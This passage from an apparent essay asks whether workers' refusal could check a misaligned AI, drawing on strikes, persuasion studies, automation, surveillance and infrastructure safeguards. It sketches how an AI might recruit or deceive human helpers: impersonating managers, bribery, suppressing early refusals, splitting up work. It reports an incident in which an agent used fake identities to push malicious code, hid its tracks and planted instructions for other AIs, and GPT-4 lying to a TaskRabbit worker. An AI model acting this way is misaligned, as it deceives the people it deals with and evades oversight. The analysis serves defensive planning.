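Communication is especially important because most people won't refuse alone. The power workers of 1977 watched what others were doing. A government paper from that year, held by Northern Ireland's public record office (PRONI, 1977), lists the degree of support in the rest of industry among the things that might make them stop work. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's willingness to act can keep almost everyone else from acting. Suppose that one person in a group of 100 will act alone, a second will act once one other person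 has, a third once two others have, and so on. All 100 will eventually act. But if the second person needs to see two others act first, only the first person will. An AI that controlled the workers' messaging system could also keep a refusal from spreading by hiding the first few refusals.

Strikers also need to be hard to replace. In Northern Ireland the army couldn't simply take over the turbines, whereas PDVSA found enough people to produce some oil and gradually increased output. Strikers must also be able to hold out as long as the other side can. German workers had to do so against Kapp for only a few days. Venezuelans went without pay or customers for two months, and many private businesses reopened before the oil workers gave up.

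### Orders from an employer nobody recognises

Workers might never realize they were taking orders from a misaligned AI, because it could send instructions in the name of a manager, a contractor or a government department. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which his colleagues were AI-generated fakes. He had been suspicious of the original email, but seeing familiar faces reassured him, and he had no reason to refuse an order that seemed to come from his own company. People committed that fraud, but an AI could use the same method.

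The AI could get a lot of other work done by paying ordinary wages, since people who look after computers rarely know what is running on them. It could also afford bribes if it needed few people. At $100,000 a year each, bribing 5,000 people would cost $500 million a year, which a profitable business could cover, while bribing the 20 million people it might need today would cost $2 trillion a year.

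Workers who discovered the truth might still keep cooperating. Some would need the money, and others might think the AI was right. An AI that could talk to each of them separately would have many chances to persuade them.

### How well AI persuades people

The best measurement of this so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four experiments, first reported in June, with a total of 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a person or an AI model that argued for it, then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person, and compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had talked to an AI about something non-political.

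The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then had 43 of the debaters spend eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. AI still did 4.1 points better. Professional fundraisers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, did worse than the debaters.

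The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

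In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had previously raised money for the charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These results are strong evidence about short text conversations, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could talk an engineer into sabotaging a grid. Giving away a few pence of a bonus is very different from risking a job or a prison sentence. The participants had volunteered to chat with strangers for pay, while a control-room operator has colleagues she has known for years. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have an advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust.

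The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. An AI that needed a worker's help for a year would probably have to keep persuading him. It could do this because it can hold thousands of conversations at once, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

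### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get a stranger's cooperation without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters for cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

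The most serious sequence of actions involved open-source software, which anyone can inspect and propose changes to. A volunteer or employee called a maintainer decides which changes to accept. The agent, running Mythos 5, researched a project's maintainers, proposed a change containing malicious code, and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

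The agent also sent people messages and files to get them, or their own AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. The agent planted instructions for other AI systems to find. If those systems had obeyed, it would have succeeded without any person agreeing to help.

AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. Security specialists in Mitchell (2026), *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, similarly warned against approval processes that rest on one person's judgement. If each maintainer had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, an agent that tried 20 projects would still have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.95²⁰).

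These events were few and happened in unusual conditions. Some tasks wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going outside the test, although it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people, and AISI can't say for certain when it understood that the people were real. AISI intends to have METR review the incident, but it declined interview requests from Scientific American, so most of what outsiders know comes from AISI's own account.

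Some commentators had suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of advertising their models when they disclosed similar incidents, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. That explanation fits this case less well, because AISI doesn't sell models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate.

### AI agents that hire people

The best-known story about an AI hiring someone comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 in 2023. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and he helped. The model came up with the lie itself, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and relayed the messages, and the task wasn't physical.

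In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model could request physical help, such as restocking, from employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The employees knew they were working for an AI and had agreed to take part. In 2026 Andon Labs ran a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire. Andon Labs is legally the employer and guarantees the staff's pay. The shop shows that an AI can recruit people for physical work, though it is also good publicity for Andon Labs. Selling gifts to passers-by doesn't test how staff would respond to a harmful order.

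RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is marketed as a way for AI agents to book people for tasks in the physical world. Far more people quickly signed up to work than there were jobs. A Wired reporter who signed up found mostly errands promoting AI companies, and earned nothing. The sign-up figures are some evidence of how many people would consider working for an AI, but very little evidence of how much work AI agents have actually commissioned.

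These cases make it plausible that an AI could find someone to deliver a parcel or plug in a cable. They are much weaker evidence that it could assemble and manage a workforce, and none involves people with a good reason to refuse.

### Why long jobs are harder to hide

Workers may see through a lie over a year even if it would have fooled them for ten minutes. The maintainer had to make only one decision, whereas people building a secret data centre would see deliveries, talk to each other and wonder who owned it. Any of them could go to the police or a journalist.

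The risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved and with time. Suppose each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance each week of becoming suspicious and reporting what they know.

| People involved | Duration | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 year | 77% |
| 500 | 4 weeks | 14% |
| 500 | 1 year | Practically zero |

An AI would probably struggle to run a large conspiracy, but people can take part in a huge project without knowing its purpose. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know they were helping build an atomic bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women spent months adjusting dials on machines that separated uranium, without being told what the machines did. Managers kept each group's knowledge separate, and workers trusted a government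 that was fighting a war.

An AI could divide up work in the same way, so the one in 1,000 chance might be far too high for people who see nothing odd. But the Manhattan Project still leaked when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Ordinary workers didn't have to know what they were building, but the bomb's designers did. An AI's most skilled helpers would probably also have to know what they were working on, at least until the AI could do their work itself.

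A report also has to reach someone who takes it more seriously than OpenAI's staff took their alert in June 2026. An AI that expected exposure might act before anyone investigated, or try to discredit whoever reported it. Even so, a worker who reports a plan can stop it while 499 others are still helping, whereas one who only stays at home would barely slow it down.

### Jobs that need many people and jobs that need one

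Refusing to cooperate is most effective when the work needs many skilled workers for a long time. If an AI needs only one approval, it can keep asking different people until someone agrees.

| Job | Willing people needed | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| Running a chip factory | Thousands, many with rare skills, for years | Very little, unless others leave too |
| Supplying fuel to a region | Many drivers and depot workers, every day | Delays a delivery |
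| Keeping a hostile city under control | Thousands of police or soldiers | Very little, unless it spreads |
| Cutting a region's power from inside its stations | A small share of the workforce | May keep one unit running |
| Approving malicious code | One maintainer | Stops the attempt, though the AI can try another project |
| Making a fraudulent payment | One employee with the authority | Stops the payment, unless a colleague can make it |
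| Opening breakers from a control room | One operator with access | Stops the order, unless the AI can send the command itself |

The table lists electricity as something to cut off because it takes far fewer people to stop a power station than to keep it running. An AI might need to deceive only one operator with a fake phone call to cause a blackout. If it wanted to rule a working economy, however, it would need engineers, drivers and repair crews to keep coming to work, and they could make its position very difficult by staying away together.

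## How automation and surveillance weaken the power to refuse

Power-station workers could cut off Northern Ireland's electricity in 1974 because the army couldn't run the turbines without them. If software could have run the turbines, or if managers had known in advance who planned to walk out, the strike might have failed at once. Some writers therefore regard the power to refuse as temporary. Automation removes people from the jobs in which they could refuse, and surveillance makes it harder for those who remain to act together.

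### Coal, oil and the power to stop them

*Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) gives a historical version of this argument. In the late nineteenth century, coal travelled from a few coalfields to factories and cities along a small number of railways, canals and ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers worked in large numbers at the main junctions, where they could cut off a whole country's energy. Between 1881 and 1905, US coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. Mitchell thinks the threat of such strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and votes for everyone.

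Oil gave workers fewer opportunities than coal to interrupt the energy supply. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so it takes fewer people to produce the same amount of energy. Pipelines replaced many of the railway workers. Tankers often left port without a fixed destination, and if workers struck at one oilfield, companies could send oil from another. The oil network worked more like an electrical grid, where flow can go around a blockage, while coal had to pass through a single main channel. Mitchell adds that American planners promoted oil in Europe after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal miners.

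A small group of oil workers at a remote site could still stop the oil, but they were easy to surround. In 1948 Iraqi strikers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline, and kept it shut for two weeks. The company then surrounded the site with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the strikers' food.

The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz rejects much of Mitchell's account. Pirani's (2025) review of Fressoz's book *More and More and More* explains that the world never switched from coal to oil, since it now burns more coal than ever. Fressoz argues that a switch that never happened can't have changed the balance between workers and governments. Dunlap's (2025) review of the book lists more specific objections, including that Mitchell compares coal and oil at different stages of their history and neglects the international coal trade, which was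 still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. Fressoz also says that the army, redundancies and foreign coal defeated the miners, and that Mitchell projected Margaret Thatcher's 1984 fight with them onto earlier decades.

The objection about trade is more damaging, because if a government could replace its own miners' coal with imports, coal was less different from oil than Mitchell claims. The growth in world coal consumption matters less, since coal mined in China gives no power to miners in Wales.

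The geographer Mazen Labban (2013), in *Book Review*, thinks Mitchell's later book on the subject gives too much credit to the physical properties of fuel and too little to unions and political alliances. He also finds it strange that workers supposedly couldn't sabotage the oil network when governments and oil companies could. Mitchell acknowledges in his article that the miners' power came partly from their organisations, so he and Labban disagree mainly about how much those organisations mattered. A data-centre technician may be very well placed to stop an AI system, but can do little if the other technicians keep working.

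### Why the lights stayed on in 1984

British miners kept their power well into the age of oil because, as *Keeping the Lights On* points out, much of the country's electricity still came from domestic coal. Their strikes in the 1970s led to electricity rationing, and in 1974 the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over the dispute and lost. Ten years later the miners struck for almost a year without causing any power cuts.

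The Conservatives had prepared for a strike. Saville (1985) describes their plan, drawn up under the politician Nicholas Ridley, to build up coal stocks at power stations, arrange for imports, encourage haulage companies to hire non-union drivers and adapt power stations to burn oil as well as coal. An appendix to the plan recommended cutting off strikers' money.

Power stations held 23 million tonnes of coal when the miners' strike began in March 1984, according to David Metz's History Today article *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost*. Metz was a civil servant in the energy department at the time. With oil and nuclear stations running as hard as possible, the coal would have lasted about six months without deliveries. But about 60 of the 170 pits kept working to some degree, most of them in Nottinghamshire and the Midlands. The union never held a national ballot, and 73 per cent of voters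 in Nottinghamshire's own ballot had opposed a strike. Weekly coal deliveries to the main generating board rose from 300,000 tonnes in early April to 650,000 by September.

A simple calculation shows how much those deliveries mattered. If 23 million tonnes would last 26 weeks, the stations were burning about 885,000 tonnes a week. The table uses that rate throughout, although the stations burned less in summer and more in winter.

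| Coal delivered each week | How long the stocks would last |
|---|---|
| None | 26 weeks |
| 300,000 tonnes | 39 weeks |
| 450,000 tonnes | 53 weeks |
| 650,000 tonnes | 98 weeks |

The miners held out for 51 weeks. The stockpile alone would have run out sooner, but with coal from the working pits it could outlast the strike. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, gives stocks of 15.5 million tonnes at the end of August, so they were falling much more slowly than they would have without deliveries. Oil also helped a great deal, supplying 44 per cent of public electricity between April and December, measured by fuel used (Hansard, 1985).

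Metz thinks a united miners' strike that began in the autumn would almost certainly have won. The government also needed help from other workers. Jones describes in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike* how delicate it was to get power-station staff to do some of the necessary work. The staff's union leaders privately feared that a victory for the miners' left-wing leadership would undermine their own moderate leadership. An AI that could run the power stations itself wouldn't need help from these workers.

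Being able to outlast a strike can also discourage strikers from continuing it. On 29 December 1984 the energy secretary guaranteed that there would be no power cuts in 1985. Jones, in *Cabinet records reveal how news media was misled over power cut threat*, says the minister timed the guarantee for its propaganda value, when the government expected another 15,000 miners to return to work.

### Replacing the air traffic controllers

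Skilled workers can lose a strike even if there is no stockpile of what they produce. On 3 August 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 US air traffic controllers walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 11,350 lost their jobs.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the striking controllers, put to work 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military controllers, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute* by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz. Airlines cut their peak-hour schedules at major airports by half. Officials had made detailed plans for a strike long before, so traffic was back to 75 per cent of normal within two days, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. The National Transportation Safety Board put capacity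 at 75 to 83 per cent of the airlines' earlier schedules and found that the FAA had not compromised its basic procedures.

These 5,900 people equaled about a third of the original workforce in number. If each worked 60 hours a week instead of 40, they supplied about half the original hours. They could handle three-quarters of the flights partly because the airlines spread those flights more evenly through the day. The work was exhausting, and some controllers worked ten-hour days, six days a week, for a year.

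Permanent replacements took longer. The FAA's training school received more than 45,000 applications within four weeks, and Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that the agency planned to triple its usual intake of 1,800 trainees a year. But the course lasted 17 to 21 weeks, and rebuilding the workforce took years.

The US air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 had believed their skills were indispensable. They lost even though no machine replaced them, because the government could cut flights, use supervisors who knew the job and wait for trainees. Most pilots didn't support the strike and kept flying. An AI that could teach newcomers, or do some of the work itself, would make replacing strikers much easier than it was for Reagan.

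### How many people the work takes now

Machinery can greatly shrink a workforce, as it has in US coal mining. In 1923, roughly 860,000 miners produced about 660 million short tons of coal. In 2023, about 45,000 people produced 578 million short tons, which is about 17 times as much per worker. Much of this change came long before modern AI, as companies moved from underground seams to huge surface mines that used large machines.

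Some mines are now removing drivers too. In May 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The trucks have no cabs, so nobody can climb in and drive one away. The mining company Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks and trains in north-western Australia from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

When an automated container terminal opened at the Chinese port of Qingdao in 2017, its operators said nine people could do work that had previously taken 60. Companies advertise their most impressive sites, so figures like this are weak evidence about the average port. US dockworkers have resisted automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts won a contract through September 2030 that keeps a ban on equipment that works without any human involvement.

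The number of people needed to run a power station depends heavily on its type. A large nuclear station typically employs 500 people or more, whereas a modern gas-fired station of similar output may need only a few dozen, and many solar farms have nobody on site most of the time. A country that replaces old power stations with solar farms may reduce its operating staff without using any AI. In manufacturing, the International Federation of Robotics counted 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers worldwide in 2023, more than double the figure seven years earlier.

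Road transport is a more recent example. In February 2026 Waymo said that about 70 people were on duty at any time to advise its fleet of roughly 3,000 self-driving cars, or about one for every 43 cars. They give the software guidance on request but don't drive the cars remotely. Other people still clean, charge and repair the cars, but a city with only such taxis would have far fewer people who could halt traffic than one with 3,000 taxi drivers.

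Remote operation can give each remaining worker more power. If nine crane operators do the work of 60, each handles almost seven times as much cargo, so one who stays at home causes a longer delay. The nine can also agree to stop more easily. But managers need to find only nine replacements, who don't have to live near the port. If workers at one of a company's two control centres strike, the company may be able to run their cranes from the other, much as oil companies could redirect their tankers.

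AI is increasing the demand for some workers. The US Census Bureau found that employment in data centres rose from 306,000 in 2016 to 501,000 in 2023. Data centres also need many electricians, whose numbers the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

Most of the work on a data centre comes before it opens. In early 2025 about 1,500 people were building the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, which was expected to need only about 100 full-time staff when finished. If the builders refused to work, they could delay new computing capacity for months, but the AI systems already running elsewhere would carry on. Growth in construction jobs therefore gives people more control over how fast AI grows than over existing systems.

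### Finding the organisers first

Surveillance can weaken workers even when their industry is hiring. Mitchell notes that miners traditionally worked in pairs in separate underground chambers and made many of their own decisions out of managers' sight, while oil workers stayed above ground under continuous supervision.

Aramco, the American-owned company that held Saudi Arabia's oil rights, also used surveillance to defeat a strike. Its workers struck for ten days in 1953 and called a general strike in July 1956. They wanted unions, political parties and a constitution. Aramco's security department identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them. The company could have the leaders removed instead of replacing the whole workforce.

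Employers can also keep organisers from being hired. In 2009 Britain's data-protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on 3,213 people for more than 40 construction companies. Many files recorded union activity or complaints about safety. The system used paper cards, so a company would not need AI to blacklist the electricians who build data centres.

Newer systems predict where workers might organise before they do so. In 2020 journalists revealed that Whole Foods, a supermarket chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its stores' risk of unionisation using more than two dozen measures, including staff complaints and the distance to the nearest union office. Managers can use such scores to decide where to send people to discourage a union, although the scores don't show how often those efforts succeed.

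Governments can do far more with such information. A leaked Chinese bulletin reports that in one week of June 2017 a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps for "education and training" and jailed another 706. Human Rights Watch analysed an app connected to the platform and found that many of the criteria for flagging people were simple, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. The platform was dangerous mainly because the state collected so much data and was willing to detain thousands of people on weak evidence.

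Moscow police have used facial recognition in the metro to detain people they expected to protest, including on a national holiday in June 2022. They caught some of these people on the way to a demonstration, which comes closer to stopping organisers before they act.

The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues published better evidence of AI's own contribution in 2023. They found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that this reduced later protests. They compared places during weather that would normally bring more people out to protest, which helps isolate the technology's effect. But facial recognition may be less useful against workers who quietly agree to ignore an order, because that is less visible than a street protest.

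Language models could help an employer detect private agreements to refuse work, because they can read what workers write to each other. Suppose 10,000 workers each send 30 work messages a day, each 30 words long. At five seconds per message, reading a day's messages would take 417 hours, so the employer would need 52 full-time readers. At $1 per million words, an AI could read them for $9 a day. The East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, and any of them could have leaked a file or warned a suspect. Using an AI for this work might also remove that risk.

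People have already tried to build such tools. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users who asked ChatGPT for help with software for monitoring social media. The users' documents described using the software to find calls for protests in Western countries and pass them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the software had been used this way, so the case is stronger evidence that people want such tools than that the tools work.

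False alarms limit what a cautious employer can do. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 workers are organisers, and the AI catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 18 organisers and about 100 other people. An employer who has to prove each case will struggle to act on a list in which about 85 per cent of the people are not organisers. But an employer who can transfer all 118 to other sites without explanation can remove almost all the organisers while losing only about 1 per cent of the workforce. Legal protection against unfair dismissal may therefore do more to preserve the power to refuse than making the surveillance less accurate.

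### Three accounts of losing this power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, treats the loss of workers' power as part of a wider decline. It argues that economies, states and culture have served people partly because they depended on people taking part. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to pay some attention to what they want. If AI does more of the work, people could keep the right to vote while losing much of their influence, even without any single breakthrough in AI.

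*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines the risk that people will deliberately use AI to seize power. Even dictators currently need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. The leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officials could avoid this problem by replacing these people with AI. Other risks in the report are that an AI might be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve an institution, and that a small group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Kapp's 1920 coup failed partly because officials in Berlin wouldn't work for him, but with enough loyal AI systems he might not have needed them.

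In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil in a country whose rulers live off oil exports. Such rulers can neglect schools and hospitals because their income doesn't depend on healthy, educated workers. Drago and Laine predict that advanced AI will likewise remove the economy's need for ordinary people, giving companies and governments less reason to invest in them. One remedy proposed on the *Intelligence Curse* website is to bring institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful.

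The accounts disagree about who benefits. In a coup, a small group gains control. In the intelligence curse, the owners of AI and the governments that tax them can become richer while most people lose their bargaining power. In gradual disempowerment, even the rich and powerful may eventually lose control to systems that nobody directs. A strike could expose and stop a coup if the group still needed enough people, but it would be harder to organise against the other two because there might be no obvious time to start.

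Mitchell's work also suggests a weakness in the comparison with oil. He criticises studies that look only at the money oil brings a government and ignore how people produce and move the oil. A government might get most of its income from AI and still depend on a few hundred technicians to keep the data centres running, so it could safely neglect everyone except them. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, also shows that oil wealth doesn't always lead a government to neglect its people.

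Another critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), notes that these gradual scenarios tend to assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. A long stall in AI, or a law that keeps people in important jobs, could break that pattern. Drago himself discusses one possible obstacle, the unwritten knowledge that makes many jobs hard to automate, in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

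### The argument that people will keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the main opposing view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in practice.

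They also expect more jobs to consist of supervising AI, because badly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth using. People could keep control without approving every action by limiting what the AI can access, installing automatic fail-safes and checking its work. If they are right, people will still be able to refuse, although they may be working in a control room instead of in a mine or on a crane.

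Much of what has happened in infrastructure since then fits this view. AI in control rooms seems to advise operators more often than it replaces them. American dockworkers still have their ban on fully automated equipment, and humanoid robots work mainly in places such as theme parks and shops. In June 2026 the US government got two advanced models withdrawn in only about a day. In rich countries, income tax and social security contributions still provide about half of all tax revenue, so governments can't yet afford to ignore workers in the way *The Intelligence Curse* describes. Nobody has documented a coup in which AI replaced the soldiers.

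OpenAI was slow to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, even though it had strong commercial reasons to control them. But this happened in a software test, where a company can try things that no regulator would allow in a power station. Still, slow adoption of AI in infrastructure gives little protection against an attacker, who can use AI against a water company that hasn't adopted it.

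Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence so far about the speed of change, but a slow change can still leave very few people in a position to refuse, as it did in coal mining. People could also supervise AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, and still lose influence, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. The nine operators at Qingdao may supervise their cranes well, but the other 51 jobs are gone. To tell which account is right, it would help to know how many supervisors there are, how easily an employer could replace them, and whether they can stop the machines or only report a problem.

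### Signs of which way a sector is moving

In any sector, workers' power to refuse is weak if the service can run for longer without them than they can manage without pay. British miners stayed on strike for 51 weeks, which would have outlasted the power stations' 26 weeks of coal, but September's deliveries, if sustained, would have stretched that supply to 98 weeks. After defeating the miners, the government continued to calculate how much coal the stations would need to withstand industrial action in the winter of 1986/87, in a Cabinet Office briefing called *Power Station Endurance*.

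| What to measure | Workers are losing power if | Workers are keeping it if |
|---|---|---|
| How long the service lasts after they stop | Stocks, spare parts or automatic controls keep it going for longer each year | It still fails within days |
| Time needed to train a replacement | AI instructions reduce it from months to days | It still takes years of practice |
| Share of the work that another site can take over | One control centre can run another's equipment | Each site needs people who know it |
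| Jobs in building and in running the system | Only construction jobs are growing | Operating and repair jobs are growing too |
| What managers know about organising | They often learn of it before most of the workers do | Workers have private ways to talk |

The number of jobs in a sector is a poor guide, on its own, to its workers' power to refuse. Data centres employ more people than they did ten years ago, but a company with several sites may be able to shift its computing away from one whose staff have walked out. A port with fewer workers might have a stronger union because its contract protects those who remain.

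Surveillance is the hardest to measure because workers may not know anyone is watching them. Unions could record how managers responded to past attempts to organise. If managers transferred or dismissed the first few organisers before those organisers spoke publicly, the managers probably had a source of information. The source may have been an informer rather than an AI, but either could stop a refusal before a second person joined it.

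## How to keep physical control usable

Physical human control mostly weakens through ordinary decisions about budgets and equipment, such as replacing a retiring operator with a remote link. Managers can choose to preserve that control without first settling how dangerous AI is, because it also helps against storms, criminals and faulty software updates.

### Listing what must keep working

Few utilities could afford to run everything by hand, so managers first have to decide which functions must survive the loss of their computers and how long each could stop. Wright and Lampe (2024), researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, describe a fictional small-town water utility in their *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook*. The utility's booster stations maintain water pressure across hilly country, and staff need one to two hours to drive to the remote ones. It has few workers,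 each trained for several jobs, and has won a grant that it wants to spend on controlling the stations through a cloud service. Its managers could accept an outage of less than a day, but not damage to essential equipment, because they can't afford replacements or many spare parts.

Their engineers therefore know to protect the pumps first and the supply second. Making such a list takes only staff time. WaterISAC similarly recommends that utilities first plan how they would respond to an attack, partly because they learn what they lack by planning. Managers are most likely to leave out things that aren't machinery, such as a pipeline company's records of whose fuel it is carrying.

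### Protecting a pump from its own controls

Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) is a way of designing equipment so that an attacker who has taken over its computers still can't do the worst damage. The US Department of Energy sponsors its development. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes 12 principles that engineers who design and run physical systems can use alongside ordinary cybersecurity.

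*Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) applies these principles to a booster station like the utility's. The software company and the cloud provider both appear reliable, with regular security fixes, round-the-clock support and encrypted connections. Lampe and Wright then assume that an attacker gets in anyway and switches the pumps on and off quickly until they break, causing damage that would take 18 months to repair.

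Rapid switching overheats large electric motors, which draw several times their normal current whenever they start. Sudden starts and stops also send harmful pressure surges through the pipes.

Lampe and Wright's solution is a timer relay, a small switch with no network connection. An electrician can wire one into the pump's starting circuit to keep the circuit open for a fixed time after the pump stops. Without the relay, an attacker who sent a start command every ten seconds could start the pump 360 times an hour. A 15-minute wait limits the pump to about four starts an hour, whatever commands the computer sends.

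Such relays typically cost tens of dollars, and most of the expense is the electrician's time. If fitting one costs $1,000, a utility with 12 stations would spend $12,000. If the attack would wreck $300,000 worth of pumps, a chance above 4 per cent of such an attack during the relays' lifetime makes them worth buying, even without counting the cost of the outage.

Even with the relay, the attacker can switch a pump off and keep it off, or keep it running when it should stop. Too much pressure can burst a water main, so training slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) recommend a pressure switch downstream of each pump, wired to the pump controller. If the controller is a networked computer, an attacker may be able to make it ignore the switch, so it is safer for the switch to break the starting circuit directly.

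Engineers can also leave out features that an attacker could misuse. In the slides, the pump only needs to be on or off, so the team controls it with a simple relay instead of a networked drive that can vary its speed. A variable-speed drive can save a lot of electricity where demand changes, so this choice wouldn't suit every pump. The vendor might also offer remote control of the chlorinator, which staff currently adjust by hand. Lampe and Wright ask whether anyone would notice the chemical running low once staff stopped inspecting the tank.

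The case is fictional, so it shows how engineers reason about an attack, not how often such devices stop one. Greater skill doesn't make a timer relay easier to override remotely, so physical limits are especially valuable against an AI. Their main weakness is that engineers have to foresee the damage, and an AI might find a harmful combination of commands that no device blocks, such as closing a valve while the pump behind it is still running.

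### Keeping the people and parts to run it by hand

In the example, if an attacker turned all the pumps on or off, staff would run the stations by hand and call the vendor. Lampe and Wright predict very little loss in this case. If the vendor reported an attack on its own systems, the utility would return to manual operation under a contract that could supply enough staff for up to two weeks. After that, it would need emergency staffing.

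Long drives increase the number of workers needed to visit remote stations. A worker who drives 90 minutes each way and spends half an hour at a station can make three visits in a 12-hour shift. If 12 remote stations each needed two visits a day, eight people would have to be on the road every day. At $60 an hour, this would cost about $81,000 for two weeks or $2.1 million for a full year. A small utility could probably afford to contract the crew for two weeks, but not to keep it on duty all year.

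The contract has two weaknesses. The contractor may have promised the same people to other towns, which would be a problem if an attack hit the whole region. Two weeks may also be too short, since hospitals take longer than that on average to recover from a cyberattack.

Wright and Lampe have the fictional utility assume that its staff will stay familiar with manual operation after the upgrade. That seems optimistic given Bainbridge's work on lost skills, because the upgrade's main benefit is that staff visit the stations less often. Running each station by hand for one shift a month would give up some of that benefit but keep the staff in practice. For 12 stations, that is 144 shifts a year, slightly fewer than one person working 12-hour shifts full time would cover.

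Keeping spares is cheaper if all the stations use the same pump, since one spare can replace any of them. If each of 12 pumps has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, the utility should expect about one failure every four years, and one spare is enough. But an attack that works on one pump would probably work on all 12, and then one spare isn't enough. This is a good reason to spend money on the relays before buying more pumps. For very expensive parts, companies can share a stock, as some US electricity companies do with transformers, although a national attack could mean they all need the same spares at once.

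### What the law makes operators practise

Some US rules already require preparation for manual operation. Pipeline companies with control rooms must have a communication plan for running the pipeline safely by hand and test it every year. The regulator proposed a fine against Colonial Pipeline partly over this requirement. Nuclear power stations must have equipment outside the main control room that can shut down the reactor.

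Reliability standards for the North American grid require operators to train each year for restoring power after a blackout, and to test the power stations that can start without outside electricity at least once every three years. Operators must also have backup arrangements for their control centres and test them for at least two hours a year. A backup control room is valuable after a fire, but if it runs the same software as the main one, it may not help against an attacker who has corrupted the software in both.

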